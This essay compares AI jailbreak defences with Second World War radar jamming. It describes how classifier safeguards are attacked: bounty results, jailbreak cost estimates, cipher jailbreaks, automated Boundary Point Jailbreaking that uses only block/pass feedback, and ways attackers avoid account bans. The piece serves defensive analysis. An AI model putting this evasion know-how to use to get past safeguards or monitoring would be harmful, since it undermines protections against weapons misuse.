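People also attacked the first generation. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement, describes a bounty of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against a prototype. Over two months, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none got answers to all ten forbidden questions with one method. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic put a more usable version online in February 2025 with eight questions about chemical weapons. It held for five days. By the end of the seventh, four participants had answers to all eight questions, and one of them had used a universal jailbreak. (Anthropic's later summary treats the two events as one bounty.)

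The public test was harder to defend than a real service. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to test the answer in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and didn't investigate people who kept triggering them. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total, and the filter was blocking them for most of that time. A developer monitoring its accounts could have treated those repeated blocks as a warning.

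### The August 2026 biology update

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It had found that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and a broad filter allowed it to release the model for other uses weeks or months earlier than a precise one would have. Biology requests are also hard to divide into safe and dangerous ones. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

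In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to review the rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology requests then fell back to Opus 5 about 85% less often. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly go through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, except where Anthropic arranges special access for professionals.

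The announcement gives no miss rate for the classifier before or after the change. Anthropic checked that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but "generally" could mean 99% or 90%. The company also didn't publish how often jailbreaks succeeded against the two versions, though it may have good reasons for keeping that private. As with Fable 5.2, the drop in blocks alone doesn't show that the classifier got better.

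Independent testers can partly fill the gap. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests with 542 expert-written biology prompts, some hazardous and others harmless or borderline. Claude Opus 5.5, whose safeguards resemble those of Fable 5.1, answered 37.3% of the harmless and borderline prompts on October 29 and 56.7% a week later, while its refusal rate on hazardous prompts stayed near 99%. The classifier seems to have improved, at least on direct requests. These results don't show how the change affected resistance to jailbreaks, and in my invented example, weaker resistance to jailbreaks is the main drawback of a higher threshold.

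Grok 4.7 is at the other end of the trade-off. It answered 97% to 99% of the harmless and borderline prompts, but the share of hazardous prompts it refused fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

A safeguard can be measured by how long an expert needs to break it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies said the team needed about 10 minutes to break the safeguards on one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the increase at about 40-fold. These figures are for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas.

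The team broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes included hardly any time spent looking for one. The 40-fold increase is therefore an unreliable measure of progress, though seven hours is still a real obstacle for a specialist. Within a single model, the time ranged from about five hours for harmful biology requests to about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributed the gains mainly to developers' investment in safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break in a public contest. The Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

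FAR.AI's leaderboard uses dollars instead of hours to measure how hard a jailbreak is to find. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that could combine in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. They tested each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains (chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber), then tested the promising ones on 24 and then 72. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the final set in any one domain. The leaderboard's dollar figure is the average cost of finding a universal combination by random search.

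| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Cost of finding one | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | About $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | About $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above about $14,200 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above about $14,200 | 0 |

The lower bound for the last two models comes from a standard rule. If $n$ random tries all fail, the true success rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce a success at least 95% of the time. After 1,000 failures, at most about one combination in 333 works. The team used that rate to price a search and got the same $14,200 for biology on Grok and Gemini, where random search also found nothing. The figure therefore reflects the length of the search more than the strength of any particular safeguard.

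Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The November 2026 results in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* are:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

At a rate of 2.9%, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts, if the attempts were independent. At Gemini 4 Neon's 6.2%, it would take 11. A single success is much less useful than a universal jailbreak, so these numbers don't contradict FAR.AI's report that it found no universal jailbreak on an earlier OpenAI model.

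Gray Swan's public contest that month drew 4,508 people, who made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded on 2.8% of them. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to break to 11.4% for the easiest. Only 1,179 participants succeeded even once, so skill or persistence still mattered a lot.

None of these measures counts false alarms, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to similar harmless ones, giving refusals more weight. It tests closed models through their developers' services. It tests open-weight models without classifiers, which is realistic because anyone can download these models and run them that way. Refusal training alone may offer little protection. *Security Stress Test* (2026), another FAR.AI evaluation,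 found that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged.

### What the prices leave out

FAR.AI's $58 estimate covers queries to the model. It applies to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and includes nothing for the risk of losing an account partway through the search, so it is too low for a beginner. It may be too high for an expert, since 77% of the hand-assembled combinations worked universally on Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

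The automatic grader also missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in a set of 600 responses that people checked, including a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of successes on every biology request, a jailbreak that worked on all of them would score about 67% on average, short of the 75% needed to count as universal. The errors can't be spread so evenly, because the same reasoning would nearly rule out universal jailbreaks for explosives, and the team did find some. Still, I would put less weight on the clean biology results than on the others.

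FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, when Anthropic was still blocking far more harmless biology than it did after the August update. That also complicates the model's biology result, but it doesn't explain why Fable 5 held up in the other four domains.

The most serious omission from Timm and colleagues' test is adaptive attacks, which they call "dynamic". The test used fixed prompts and fixed follow-ups. An adaptive attack changes its prompts according to how the target responds, and it can work where fixed ones stop making progress. The team left these attacks out because running a separate search for every combination would have taken too many resources, but a real attacker needs only one search to succeed.

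In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking against the company's own deployed classifiers. The method searches by trial and error for text that makes a classifier pass a harmful request. Across three Claude models, 92% to 100% of a set of 25 harmful biology prompts then got past the classifier that reads both sides of an exchange. Anthropic had earlier reported that no red-teamer had found a universal jailbreak against its second-generation system, but that record of human effort was a poor guide to what an automated search could do.

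The result doesn't show how much it would cost to break Fable 5, which wasn't among the models tested. Defenders may also notice an automated search, since its failed attempts can reveal the account behind it. A fixed jailbreak bought or copied from someone else gives them much less warning.

Even an accurate price wouldn't show how much harm a jailbreak allows. A cheap jailbreak may matter less than an expensive one if its answers are wrong. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a scale that also considers the capability an attacker gains, the range of requests a jailbreak covers and how easy it is to use.

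### How much capability a jailbreak costs

Many jailbreaks make the model worse at the task. If a request is encoded, for example, the model has to decode it, work out the answer and perhaps encode that too. Anthropic found that some methods cut a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, from 74% to 32%. Guessing would score about 25%. Researchers call this loss the "jailbreak tax". Earlier work on older models found that it ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the method.

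More capable models lose less of their performance when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to five Claude models and tested each on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. They tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average. Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at maximum length, lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, it did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

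Better models are better at decoding, which is a large part of the explanation. In a sample of transcripts, success at decoding the question correlated closely with success at answering it, and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that defeated Haiku 4.5. Similarly, a radar receiver's own processing strengthens an exact electronic copy of the radar's pulse. In both cases, improving the detecting side also helps the evading side.

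Most of the 28 jailbreaks didn't get past the current classifiers, so their average performance loss is weak evidence about an attack that would work today. Some complex ciphers evaded the classifier more than half the time but reduced the model's performance by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, by contrast, reduced performance by less than 5% on all three protected models. Making it better at evasion didn't make the answers worse, probably because it leaves the question unchanged and the model can ignore the added text.

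Some of the jailbreak tax remains on harder tasks. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced performance by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and by 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment with a longer agentic task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 fell by 40% on average. Timm and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the tax disappears as models improve, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Still, a developer can't rely on the tax for protection when the attack that best evades its classifier is also among those that weaken the model least.

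## What each side can learn about the other

Someone looking for a jailbreak learns a little about the filter from every attempt. Jammer designers usually had to rely instead on prisoners, wreckage, decoded messages and aircraft sent to pick up enemy signals. That information determined which countermeasures they could build, and one wrong number could make a jammer useless.

### Knickebein

In 1940 and 1941, German bombers found British cities at night by following radio beams, which the British tried to jam. Both the beams and the jamming travelled only one way, so the British lacked the advantage a jammer has against radar, which depends on an echo.

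The first system, Knickebein ("crooked leg"), grew out of equipment that helped airliners land in bad weather. A station sent Morse dots in one narrow beam and dashes in another beside it. Where the two overlapped, the dots filled the gaps between the dashes and the pilot heard a steady note. The overlap formed a lane 0.3 degrees wide, or about half a mile at a distance of 100 miles. The bomber flew along this lane until it crossed a second one from another station, where the crew dropped their bombs. The bombers needed no new receiver, because the one they used for landing also picked up Knickebein.

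R. V. Jones, a physicist who ran scientific intelligence for the British air staff, worked out the system from scattered evidence. *Scientific Intelligence*, the CIA's annotated reprint of his 1947 lecture, describes how. A German document mentioned a radio system for bombing blind, and in March 1940 prisoners began to use the name Knickebein. In June, an intercepted message showed that one bomber force could use it. That force flew Heinkel 111s, whose radios the British already knew, so its beams had to be between about 28 and 35 MHz. On 21 June, a search aircraft found the beams at the expected frequencies and location.

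The flight nearly didn't happen, because an expert on radio waves had argued that such short waves could not bend far enough round the earth to reach a bomber over England. Only a personal order from Churchill kept the search going. Jones concluded that such experts are as fallible as other sources of evidence and shouldn't have the final word on what the enemy has built.

The first British jammers were converted hospital diathermy sets, which heat a patient's tissue with radio waves. A purpose-built 500-watt jammer called Aspirin followed. It sent Morse dashes on the beam's frequencies, so a pilot who had reached the correct lane would keep hearing dashes and keep turning.

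Accounts differ on how well this worked. Jones said the jammers upset the beams and many bombs meant for London fell in open country. The pamphlet reprinted by the USAF Test Pilot School goes further and describes the beam as "literally bent". Alfred Price, the historian of the radar war, rejects that story in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003). The British didn't synchronise their dashes with the German signals, so any bending was accidental. German airmen also told him they could usually hear the beam through the jamming. This is plausible because Aspirin spread its 500 watts in all directions, while Knickebein concentrated the same power in a narrow beam.

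Price instead thinks Aspirin succeeded because the jamming showed German crews that the British knew where the beams were. The crews began to fear that night fighters would be waiting there, and most refused to follow the beams over enemy territory. The RAF tried sending fighters along the beams a few times, without success. Price's witnesses were recalling events from long before, but his explanation fits the power of the transmitters better than Jones's does.

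### X-Gerät and the raid on Coventry

The next system, X-Gerät, was more accurate because it used higher frequencies, from 66 to 75 MHz. The bomber followed one beam towards the target and crossed three others on the way. The last two crossings were 5 km apart, and the bombs had to be released 5 km after the last one. A crew member started a clock at the first of these two crossings. At the second, the clock began to run backwards, and the bombs dropped automatically when it reached zero. This worked as long as the bomber held its speed, because it then covered both 5 km stretches in the same time.

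Only one unit, Kampfgruppe 100, had the equipment, and it dropped incendiaries to mark targets for everyone else. British codebreakers read the settings sent to the beam stations, which gave angles to within 5 seconds of arc, or about 13 feet at 100 miles. The figure was genuine, but it led British intelligence to overrate the system badly. Bombs scatter much more widely than that, and British and French maps disagreed on latitude and longitude by about 150 metres.

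By mid-November 1940, the British had a few jammers, called Bromide, in service against X-Gerät. One stood on the bombers' route to Coventry on the night of 14 November. It probably transmitted on the correct radio frequency, but its audible tone was wrong. The dots and dashes in a beam are bursts of such a tone, carried by the radio wave. X-Gerät's tone was 2,000 Hz, but the British had measured it wrongly and set Bromide to 1,500 Hz, the tone that Knickebein used.

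An airman listening in a noisy cockpit would have struggled to tell the two tones apart, so the British did not expect a small difference to matter. However, the new German receiver had a sharp filter that passed the 2,000 Hz tone to a pointer in front of the pilot and blocked the jamming, so no one had to distinguish the tones by ear. Bromide's power was wasted, just as a radar jammer's is when it falls outside the receiver's band. The raid killed more than 500 people and burned large parts of the city.

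More careful listening would have corrected the tone, but it could not have revealed the filter, because a receiver transmits nothing. The British found the filter by examining a set from a Kampfgruppe 100 aircraft that had crashed in England. They then changed the jammers' tone as a top priority, and Jones considered X-Gerät beaten by January 1941.

### Y-Gerät

Jones understood the third system, Y-Gerät, before the Germans came to rely on it. It needed only one beam, which gave the bomber its direction. A ground station measured the bomber's distance by sending a signal, which equipment in the aircraft sent back, and timing the delay. When the distance was right, the station told the crew to drop their bombs. Hackaday's *Beeping the Enemy Into Submission* (2018) notes that Y-Gerät, unlike the earlier systems, did not give away the target before a raid.

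The main clue came from a report more than a year old. In the autumn of 1939, the British naval attaché in Oslo received an anonymous letter offering information about German weapons. The British accepted by changing the opening words of a news broadcast in German, as the letter asked, and the report arrived. Many people thought it was a German plant because they doubted that one person could know so much. The report described this way of measuring distance but didn't mention beams, and Jones guessed that Y-Gerät combined the two. The system's code name, Wotan, suggested a single beam, since the god Wotan had one eye. This was luck, because the Germans had also called X-Gerät Wotan, and it used several beams.

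Because the bomber had to reply to the ground station, the British could receive the reply and send it back too. They used the BBC's idle television transmitter in north London, which happened to cover the right frequency. The German station then received a mixture of the two signals, so it measured the wrong delay and got the wrong distance. The British started at low power and raised it over several nights. At first, the German aircrews blamed the ground stations for bad signals, and the ground stations blamed loose connections in the aircraft.

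According to Jones, the Germans found Y-Gerät jammed the first time they relied on it to mark a target. The British had months of warning and knew how the system worked, so they could feed it a false distance instead of trying to drown it out. They also knew a great deal about X-Gerät, including its frequencies and the layout of its beams, but one wrong detail was enough to defeat the jammer.

### The raid on Bruneval

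German bombers that crashed in Britain gave the British a steady supply of equipment, documents and prisoners. The British had no such supply for the radars that defended Germany, so they relied on air photographs, agents and radio listening, and in one case they went and took the equipment.

Jones's staff knew that the Germans had a radar called Würzburg and suspected it helped control night fighters. It was probably too small to find on a photograph without a hint of where to look. They guessed the Germans would put it beside larger radars that the British had already located, so they searched every photograph of those sites. Near Bruneval, on the French coast, they found a speck so small that they compared several photographs to make sure it wasn't dust. A pilot then flew low past the site and brought back a clear picture.

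On the night of 27 February 1942, about 120 British troops raided the site, most of them by parachute. C. W. H. Cox, an RAF radio mechanic who had never flown before he volunteered, dismantled the Würzburg in the dark and under fire. Two of the raiders died and the Germans captured six.

The British could learn a radar's frequency by listening, and that was the most important fact for chaff. Würzburg worked at around 500 MHz, which gives a half-wavelength of 30 cm, and the strips the RAF later dropped were 30 cm long. With the parts from the raid, engineers could also examine the receiver, as they had with X-Gerät, and see how it handled an echo, how far its crew could retune it and whether any circuit rejected interference. The raid was part of a longer effort. Jones said that by the end of 1942 his section knew the whole German defence system and could specify the countermeasures needed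 against it.

Some of that knowledge was dangerous to collect. Late in 1942, the British needed to confirm a few facts about the radar in German night fighters, so they sent out an aircraft with a listening receiver to attract a fighter. The fighter attacked 11 times and wounded nearly everyone on board. The receiver's operator, hit in the head, kept listening and warned the pilot of each new approach. On the way home, the crew dropped their most badly wounded member by parachute over Canterbury with the log of observations, in case the others didn't survive the landing.

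### Judging whether jamming works

A jammer's crew can't see the enemy's screen. After the British corrected Bromide's tone, Kampfgruppe 100 never led another raid as destructive as the one on Coventry, and British intelligence concluded that the jamming now worked. Price believed this too, until he asked half a dozen of the unit's radio operators about the jamming at a reunion, and none could remember hearing any.

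Hubert Langerfeld, the officer who had set up the beams, explained why. The Germans had expected jamming, so they switched on false beams early and tuned them conspicuously to give the British something to jam. The real beams usually came on only a few minutes before the first bombers arrived. Price later went through the unit's raid reports and found only four cases of effective jamming.

The later raids were weaker for other reasons. The bombers reached Coventry on a clear night with a full moon, and the city had weak gun defences and many old timbered buildings. Some of the crews who followed Kampfgruppe 100 thought they could have found the city without markers. On darker nights, against cities that burned less easily, the unit's dozen or so aircraft couldn't mark a target well enough. Bromide was useless on 14 November because its tone was wrong, but correcting the tone might not have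 saved Coventry.

The Germans had trouble judging results as well. An official British despatch in The Gazette says that a second such raid on Coventry soon afterwards might have created a serious situation, but the Germans thought it unnecessary. According to Jones, they did not manage a single photographic flight over London from January 1941 to September 1944.

People also saw jamming where there was none. In the summer of 1944, the RAF became convinced that the Germans were jamming the radar in some of its night fighters and retuned every set in the group that supported its bombers. This didn't help, because the interference wasn't German jamming. The same group also lost aircraft on sorties to jam the radio control of the V-2 rocket, which didn't have any.

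Bomber losses gave a rough measure of success, but they varied by chance. If 750 bombers each have a 5% chance of being lost, the expected loss is 37 or 38, with a standard deviation of about 6. A new jammer that cut the rate to 4.5% would save about four aircraft a raid, too few to notice without many raids to compare. Weather and the choice of target made the comparison harder. Only a dramatic effect was obvious at once, as when the RAF first dropped chaff over Hamburg in July 1943. Crews saw the searchlights waving aimlessly, and British listeners heard the German controllers' confusion over the radio.

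The best evidence usually came after the war. Price (1985), in *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*, based his conclusions about American jamming on interrogations of German and Japanese officers and technicians. Even with this evidence, he could only estimate that jamming and related measures saved the RAF about a thousand heavy bombers, since nobody can say which aircraft would otherwise have been lost.

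### The cost of transmitting

A radar also gives information to anyone who can receive its pulses. Because a pulse has to travel only one way to reach the enemy, he can often detect the radar from much further away than the radar can detect him. In 1943, the radar on British night fighters could find an aircraft at up to 3.5 miles, while a receiver called Serrate on the same fighters could pick up a German night fighter's radar from 50 miles if that radar was pointing towards them.

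Detecting a signal rarely led to shooting down its source. In its first three months, the squadron that used Serrate reported 1,180 contacts and claimed 13 aircraft destroyed. The method also depended on the enemy's choice of frequency. When the Germans changed to a new radar, the SN-2, the squadron's contacts fell to seven in July 1944.

British bombers revealed themselves in the same way. Many carried Monica, a small tail radar that beeped when an aircraft came up behind. It was a poor warning because it also beeped for other bombers in the stream. According to Aircrew Remembered, the Germans had taken Monica sets from downed bombers by March 1943. They then built a receiver called Flensburg that let night fighters home in on Monica's signal.

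The British learned of Flensburg in July 1944, when a Ju 88 night fighter carrying one landed in England by mistake. Heroes Of Our Time's *One of Our Junkers Has Landed* describes the tests that followed. Flensburg picked up Monica from 45 miles away, and possibly from as far as 130. Bomber Command didn't believe the first results, or those of a second test with a few Lancasters. A demonstration with more than 70 Lancasters finally persuaded it, and at the end of August it ordered crews to switch off or remove Monica. German fighters had by then been able to home in on Monica for months, so a device meant to protect the bombers had probably done them more harm than good.

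German fighters could also home on H2S, the radar that bombers used to see the ground through cloud. The aircraft that marked targets for the rest were the first to carry it, so a fighter that followed the signal could find the whole stream. The RAF kept H2S anyway because it helped crews find their targets and, in one mode, could warn them of aircraft approaching from below. German airmen in the east complained that the Soviet air force had so little radar that there was nothing to home on.

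Both sides faced this problem in every theatre. Price notes that an American submarine, the Batfish, sank three Japanese submarines on successive nights by homing on their radar. German night fighters carried a device that identified them to their own side, and late in the war the British could also trigger it and home on its reply. Crews who switched it off risked being shot down by German guns.

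### How much secrecy helps an AI developer

A hidden filter in a receiver could defeat Bromide, so an AI developer might hope to gain as much by hiding the details of its model. Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested this idea on a small scale. They trained a simple image classifier, standing in for Blue's AI, to sort small pictures into ten categories, and it got 73% of them right. They then played a Red attacker with different amounts of knowledge about the classifier, making slight changes to the pictures to cause mistakes.

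Where Red lacked Blue's exact model, it trained a substitute, worked out the changes that would fool the substitute, and used the same changes against Blue. The results were:

| What Red knew about Blue's model | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the trained values inside it | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
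| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy barely protected Blue, though it made Red work harder, because Red had to collect its own data and train its own model. Red cut Blue's accuracy by 65 percentage points with full knowledge and by 55 with none. Blurring Red's training pictures to imitate a different camera raised Blue's accuracy only from 18% to 20%. Guessing would give 10%.

The experiment used one simple attack on one small model, and it gave Red the direct digital access that RAND's scenario ruled out. The researchers recommended repeating it on the military's real systems. Its exact figures therefore mean little for a chatbot, but models trained for the same job seem to share many weaknesses, and this is probably true of language models too. For example, the public jailbreak still worked unchanged on DeepSeek's next model.

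In one respect, the experiment made defense too easy for Blue. A jailbreaker can try attacks on a model and improve them, but when Red knew nothing, it also couldn't refine its pictures by testing them on Blue's model.

### What a jailbreaker can see

A jailbreaker learns within seconds whether a prompt got past the safeguards. If it didn't, he can change a few words and try again. A wartime jammer couldn't see the enemy's radar screen, and might not learn whether the jamming had worked until prisoners were interrogated after the war. But a jailbreaker without expert knowledge may not be able to tell whether a dangerous answer is correct.

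In 2025, researchers adapted their attacks to each published defence they tested and broke most of them. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed that it could automate attacks on the strongest deployed filters using only feedback on whether the filter blocked each attempt.

These attempts are cheap. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which introduced the method that Zhu and colleagues also used, reports that the search took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's filter, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against the one OpenAI used for GPT-5, or at most a twentieth of a cent per query. Skill was a bigger barrier than money. AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help.

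A developer could try to make the feedback less reliable, as Langerfeld did with his false beams. It might delay its response to a suspicious account so the user can't tell which request caused it. This is harder for a company with customers than it was for the Luftwaffe. Honest users need to know when a filter has blocked their request, and a deliberately false answer could hurt someone with a good reason for asking.

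### What a developer can see

A jailbreaker has to send queries to learn anything, and the developer receives every one of them. A bomber using Monica, a tail-warning radar, had a similar problem because German night fighters could home in on its signals. AISI ran its searches on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. It says repeated blocks would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account.

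Spotting such a search requires looking at several exchanges together. A single failed attempt is hard to distinguish from any other blocked request, even for Anthropic's newer filter, which reads both sides of an exchange. AISI therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many exchanges. It doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough, because its method for finding weaknesses is general and can be run again on the improved classifiers.

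Account bans protect best against inefficient searches for a jailbreak. Suppose a developer closes any account after 100 blocked requests, and the filter blocks half of an attacker's queries. A search of 660,000 queries would then use up 3,300 accounts. Opening that many is expensive and conspicuous, especially if the developer can link them through payment details or similar prompts. A method that needs only 6,600 queries would use up 33 accounts, so attackers have a strong reason to make their searches more efficient.

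The limit of 100 blocked requests would rarely affect an ordinary customer. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, that customer would have to send about 200,000 to reach the limit. A virologist might have one request in ten blocked and lose the account after 1,000. False alarms are concentrated among people whose work resembles what the filter is meant to block, so banning users based only on the number of blocks would exclude many of them. The developer needs other evidence before it closes an account, such as a human review or proof of identity, and collecting that evidence gives a real attacker more time.

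Monitoring can also detect an attack too late to stop the model from answering, especially when the attacker starts with a working jailbreak. The developer may still learn from stored conversations what the model disclosed, which is more than a radar crew could learn about an aircraft it had missed.

Sharing information between companies also helps, because an attacker banned by one developer can move to another, and a method that works against one company's filter may work against its competitors' filters. AISI's method did, and AISI told both Anthropic and OpenAI about it before publishing, after which each developed specific measures against it. Developers can warn each other about suspicious accounts and patterns of prompts in the same way.

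Such warnings cover only attacks that someone has noticed, and an attacker can change an account name or a payment card more easily than a method. Details of the method are more useful to defenders but more dangerous if they leak. AISI withheld some of these details from its publication, along with the attack text and the code. Sharing also can't help with practice that no company sees. An attacker can download an open-weight model, train a filter to stand in for the real one, and search for weaknesses there, much as RAND's Red did with its substitute. The attacks he finds may not work on the real system, but he can make as many attempts as he likes on his own computer, and the developer sees only the few he sends.

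## When to reveal a new method

Using a new method for real may reveal enough for an opponent to counter or copy it, while testing it in private reveals nothing to him. Churchill's war memoir *The Hinge of Fate* gives an example. British aircraft had been using radar to find surfaced U-boats. In the autumn of 1942, the Germans began fitting U-boats with receivers that picked up the radar's signals, which gave the crews time to dive. The aircraft sank fewer U-boats, and merchant shipping losses rose.

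Chaff was even easier to learn from. The strips fell to the ground, where anyone could pick them up and measure them. Copying them took little more than metallised paper and a cutting machine. Before using chaff, the British had to consider what would happen if the Germans dropped it over Britain.

### Why the British held Window back

Window, the British version of chaff, was ready by early 1942. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, wanted to use it to protect his crews. Sholto Douglas, who ran Fighter Command and so depended on radar to defend Britain, objected. According to The History Man at Large (2011), the dispute reached the War Cabinet, which decided that the risks outweighed the benefits.

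Harris kept asking for permission to use Window. According to Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*, tests had shown Bomber Command by early 1943 that it would work very well. By that spring, Harris could also argue that most German bombers were in Russia, few were raiding Britain, and far more British bombers were flying to Germany than a year earlier. On 15 July 1943 he got permission to try Window on an operation of his choice, and he chose Hamburg.

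A small change in the loss rate mattered a great deal to the crews. A tour was normally 30 operations. At the 1942 average of 4.1% per operation, about 28% of crews would finish a tour without being shot down, compared with about 40% at 3%.

The Germans were keeping the same secret. They called chaff Düppel and tried to prevent any mention of it. *Düppel considerations* summarises a German wartime document that lists what the Germans knew and when. A conference of professors discussed the threat in January 1942. That October, a section of the air ministry called for immediate action against it. In January 1943, the test centre at Werneuchen reported on jamming with Düppel and suggested a defence based on the Doppler shift, which distinguishes moving aircraft from drifting strips. The first demonstration it lists of such a device, called Würzlaus, was on 10 August, more than two weeks after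 the British had used Window over Hamburg.

### Losses before and after Hamburg

On the night of 24–25 July 1943, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg and 12 did not return, according to RallyPoint's *Operation Gomorrah is launched*. The Canadian government's official history gives the June losses for each bomber group, and its chapter *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* covers the Berlin raids that followed.

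| Period or raid | Window in use? | Share of aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1942, average | No | 4.1% |
| June 1943, by group | No | 3.8% to 7.1% |
| Hamburg, 24–25 July | Yes | 1.5% |
| All night operations in the ten nights from 24 July | Yes | 3.0% |
| Berlin, 31 August | Yes | 7.6% |
| Berlin, 3–4 September | Yes | 6.3% |

At a loss rate of 5%, the RAF would have lost about 40 aircraft in the first Hamburg raid, so chance can't explain a loss of only 12. But the comparison with June makes Window look somewhat more effective than it was, because many of the June raids were against the Ruhr, which had some of the strongest defences in Germany.

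The effect soon shrank. Excluding the first raid, the loss rate for the ten-night period was about 3.4%. By the end of August, German fighters were hunting by eye over the target, and losses on the Berlin raids were as bad as in the worst months before Window. Berlin was a longer and more dangerous trip than Hamburg, so those losses don't prove that Window had stopped working. Bombers that strayed from the cover of the chaff suffered most, which suggests that it still protected the others.

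### Whether the delay was worth it

Britain had less to lose from chaff than Germany did. German bombing killed 167 civilians in Britain in July 1943. In the ten nights from 24 July, Bomber Command lost 130 aircraft carrying around 800 men, even while using chaff. Harris could have made a similar argument in 1942, since Germany had sent bombers east to invade the Soviet Union the summer before. But other German bombers were still raiding cities such as Bath and York that spring, and Douglas had to plan for the possibility that the rest would return.

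The delay did not keep the idea from the Germans, who already had it. They had not used it because the British might copy it and had far more bombers to protect. Once the British had dropped Window, the Germans no longer had that reason to hold back, and Price records that German bombers later also used Düppel, as Douglas had expected.

Holding a method back makes more sense if its owner uses the time to prepare a defence against it. By the summer of 1943, the RAF had ordered an American night-fighter radar, the SCR-720, that coped with chaff much better than its existing sets. The Germans had the same months to prepare, and a promising idea in January, but they had no effective defence in service when the raid came. Secrecy may have been partly to blame, because engineers can't work on a threat they aren't allowed to hear about. The defence may also have been hard to build.

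A better argument for waiting is that if surprise lasts only a few weeks, it should be used when it will protect the most aircraft. A force of 800 bombers gains twice as much from those weeks as a force of 400, and Bomber Command was growing. This argument fails if part of the benefit is permanent. The RAF went on dropping Window until the end of the war, presumably because it still helped. If the lasting benefit was a loss rate only half a percentage point lower, the RAF lost 50 more aircraft, with about 350 men in them, for every 10,000 sorties it flew without Window.

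On balance, caution was reasonable in early 1942, when the Luftwaffe might have come back and the RAF had no good defence. The wait from spring to July 1943 is much harder to justify. The tests had succeeded, the German bombers were elsewhere, and several of Harris's groups were losing about 5% of their aircraft on each operation.

### Reserve modes and spare models

Armed forces still hold methods back for war. A wartime reserve mode is a radar setting, such as a frequency or a pattern of pulses, that the owner never transmits in peacetime. Aircraft identify radars by comparing the signals they receive with a library of recorded ones. If a setting isn't in the library, the aircraft's warning receiver may misidentify the radar or miss it, and its jammer has no prepared response. This advantage lasts until the enemy records the new signal and updates the library.

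The weakness of a reserve mode is that its owner can't test it against the real opponent. The owner can try it against their own jammers where no one is listening, but crews get little practice with it, and a fault may appear only in battle. The British had this problem with Bromide, which failed because of a filter they hadn't known about. A reserve mode also gives less protection against a jammer that records each pulse and sends it back, since that jammer works without having to identify the radar first.

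Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested something similar for AI, which they called "shelved models". The defender splits its training data into several parts and trains a separate model on each. It deploys one and keeps the others in reserve. If it learns that an enemy may have stolen the deployed model, it switches to a spare, so the enemy no longer knows the exact model it is attacking.

Splitting the training data leaves each model with less to learn from. Against an attacker with no inside knowledge, models trained on a third of the data got 10% to 12% of images right, while a single model trained on all of it got 18%. The single model's score fell to 8% if the attacker had stolen it. If the spares get 11% right and Blue notices any theft at once, splitting the data gives better accuracy only when the chance of theft is above about 70%. RAND likewise recommended splitting only when such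 an attack is very likely.

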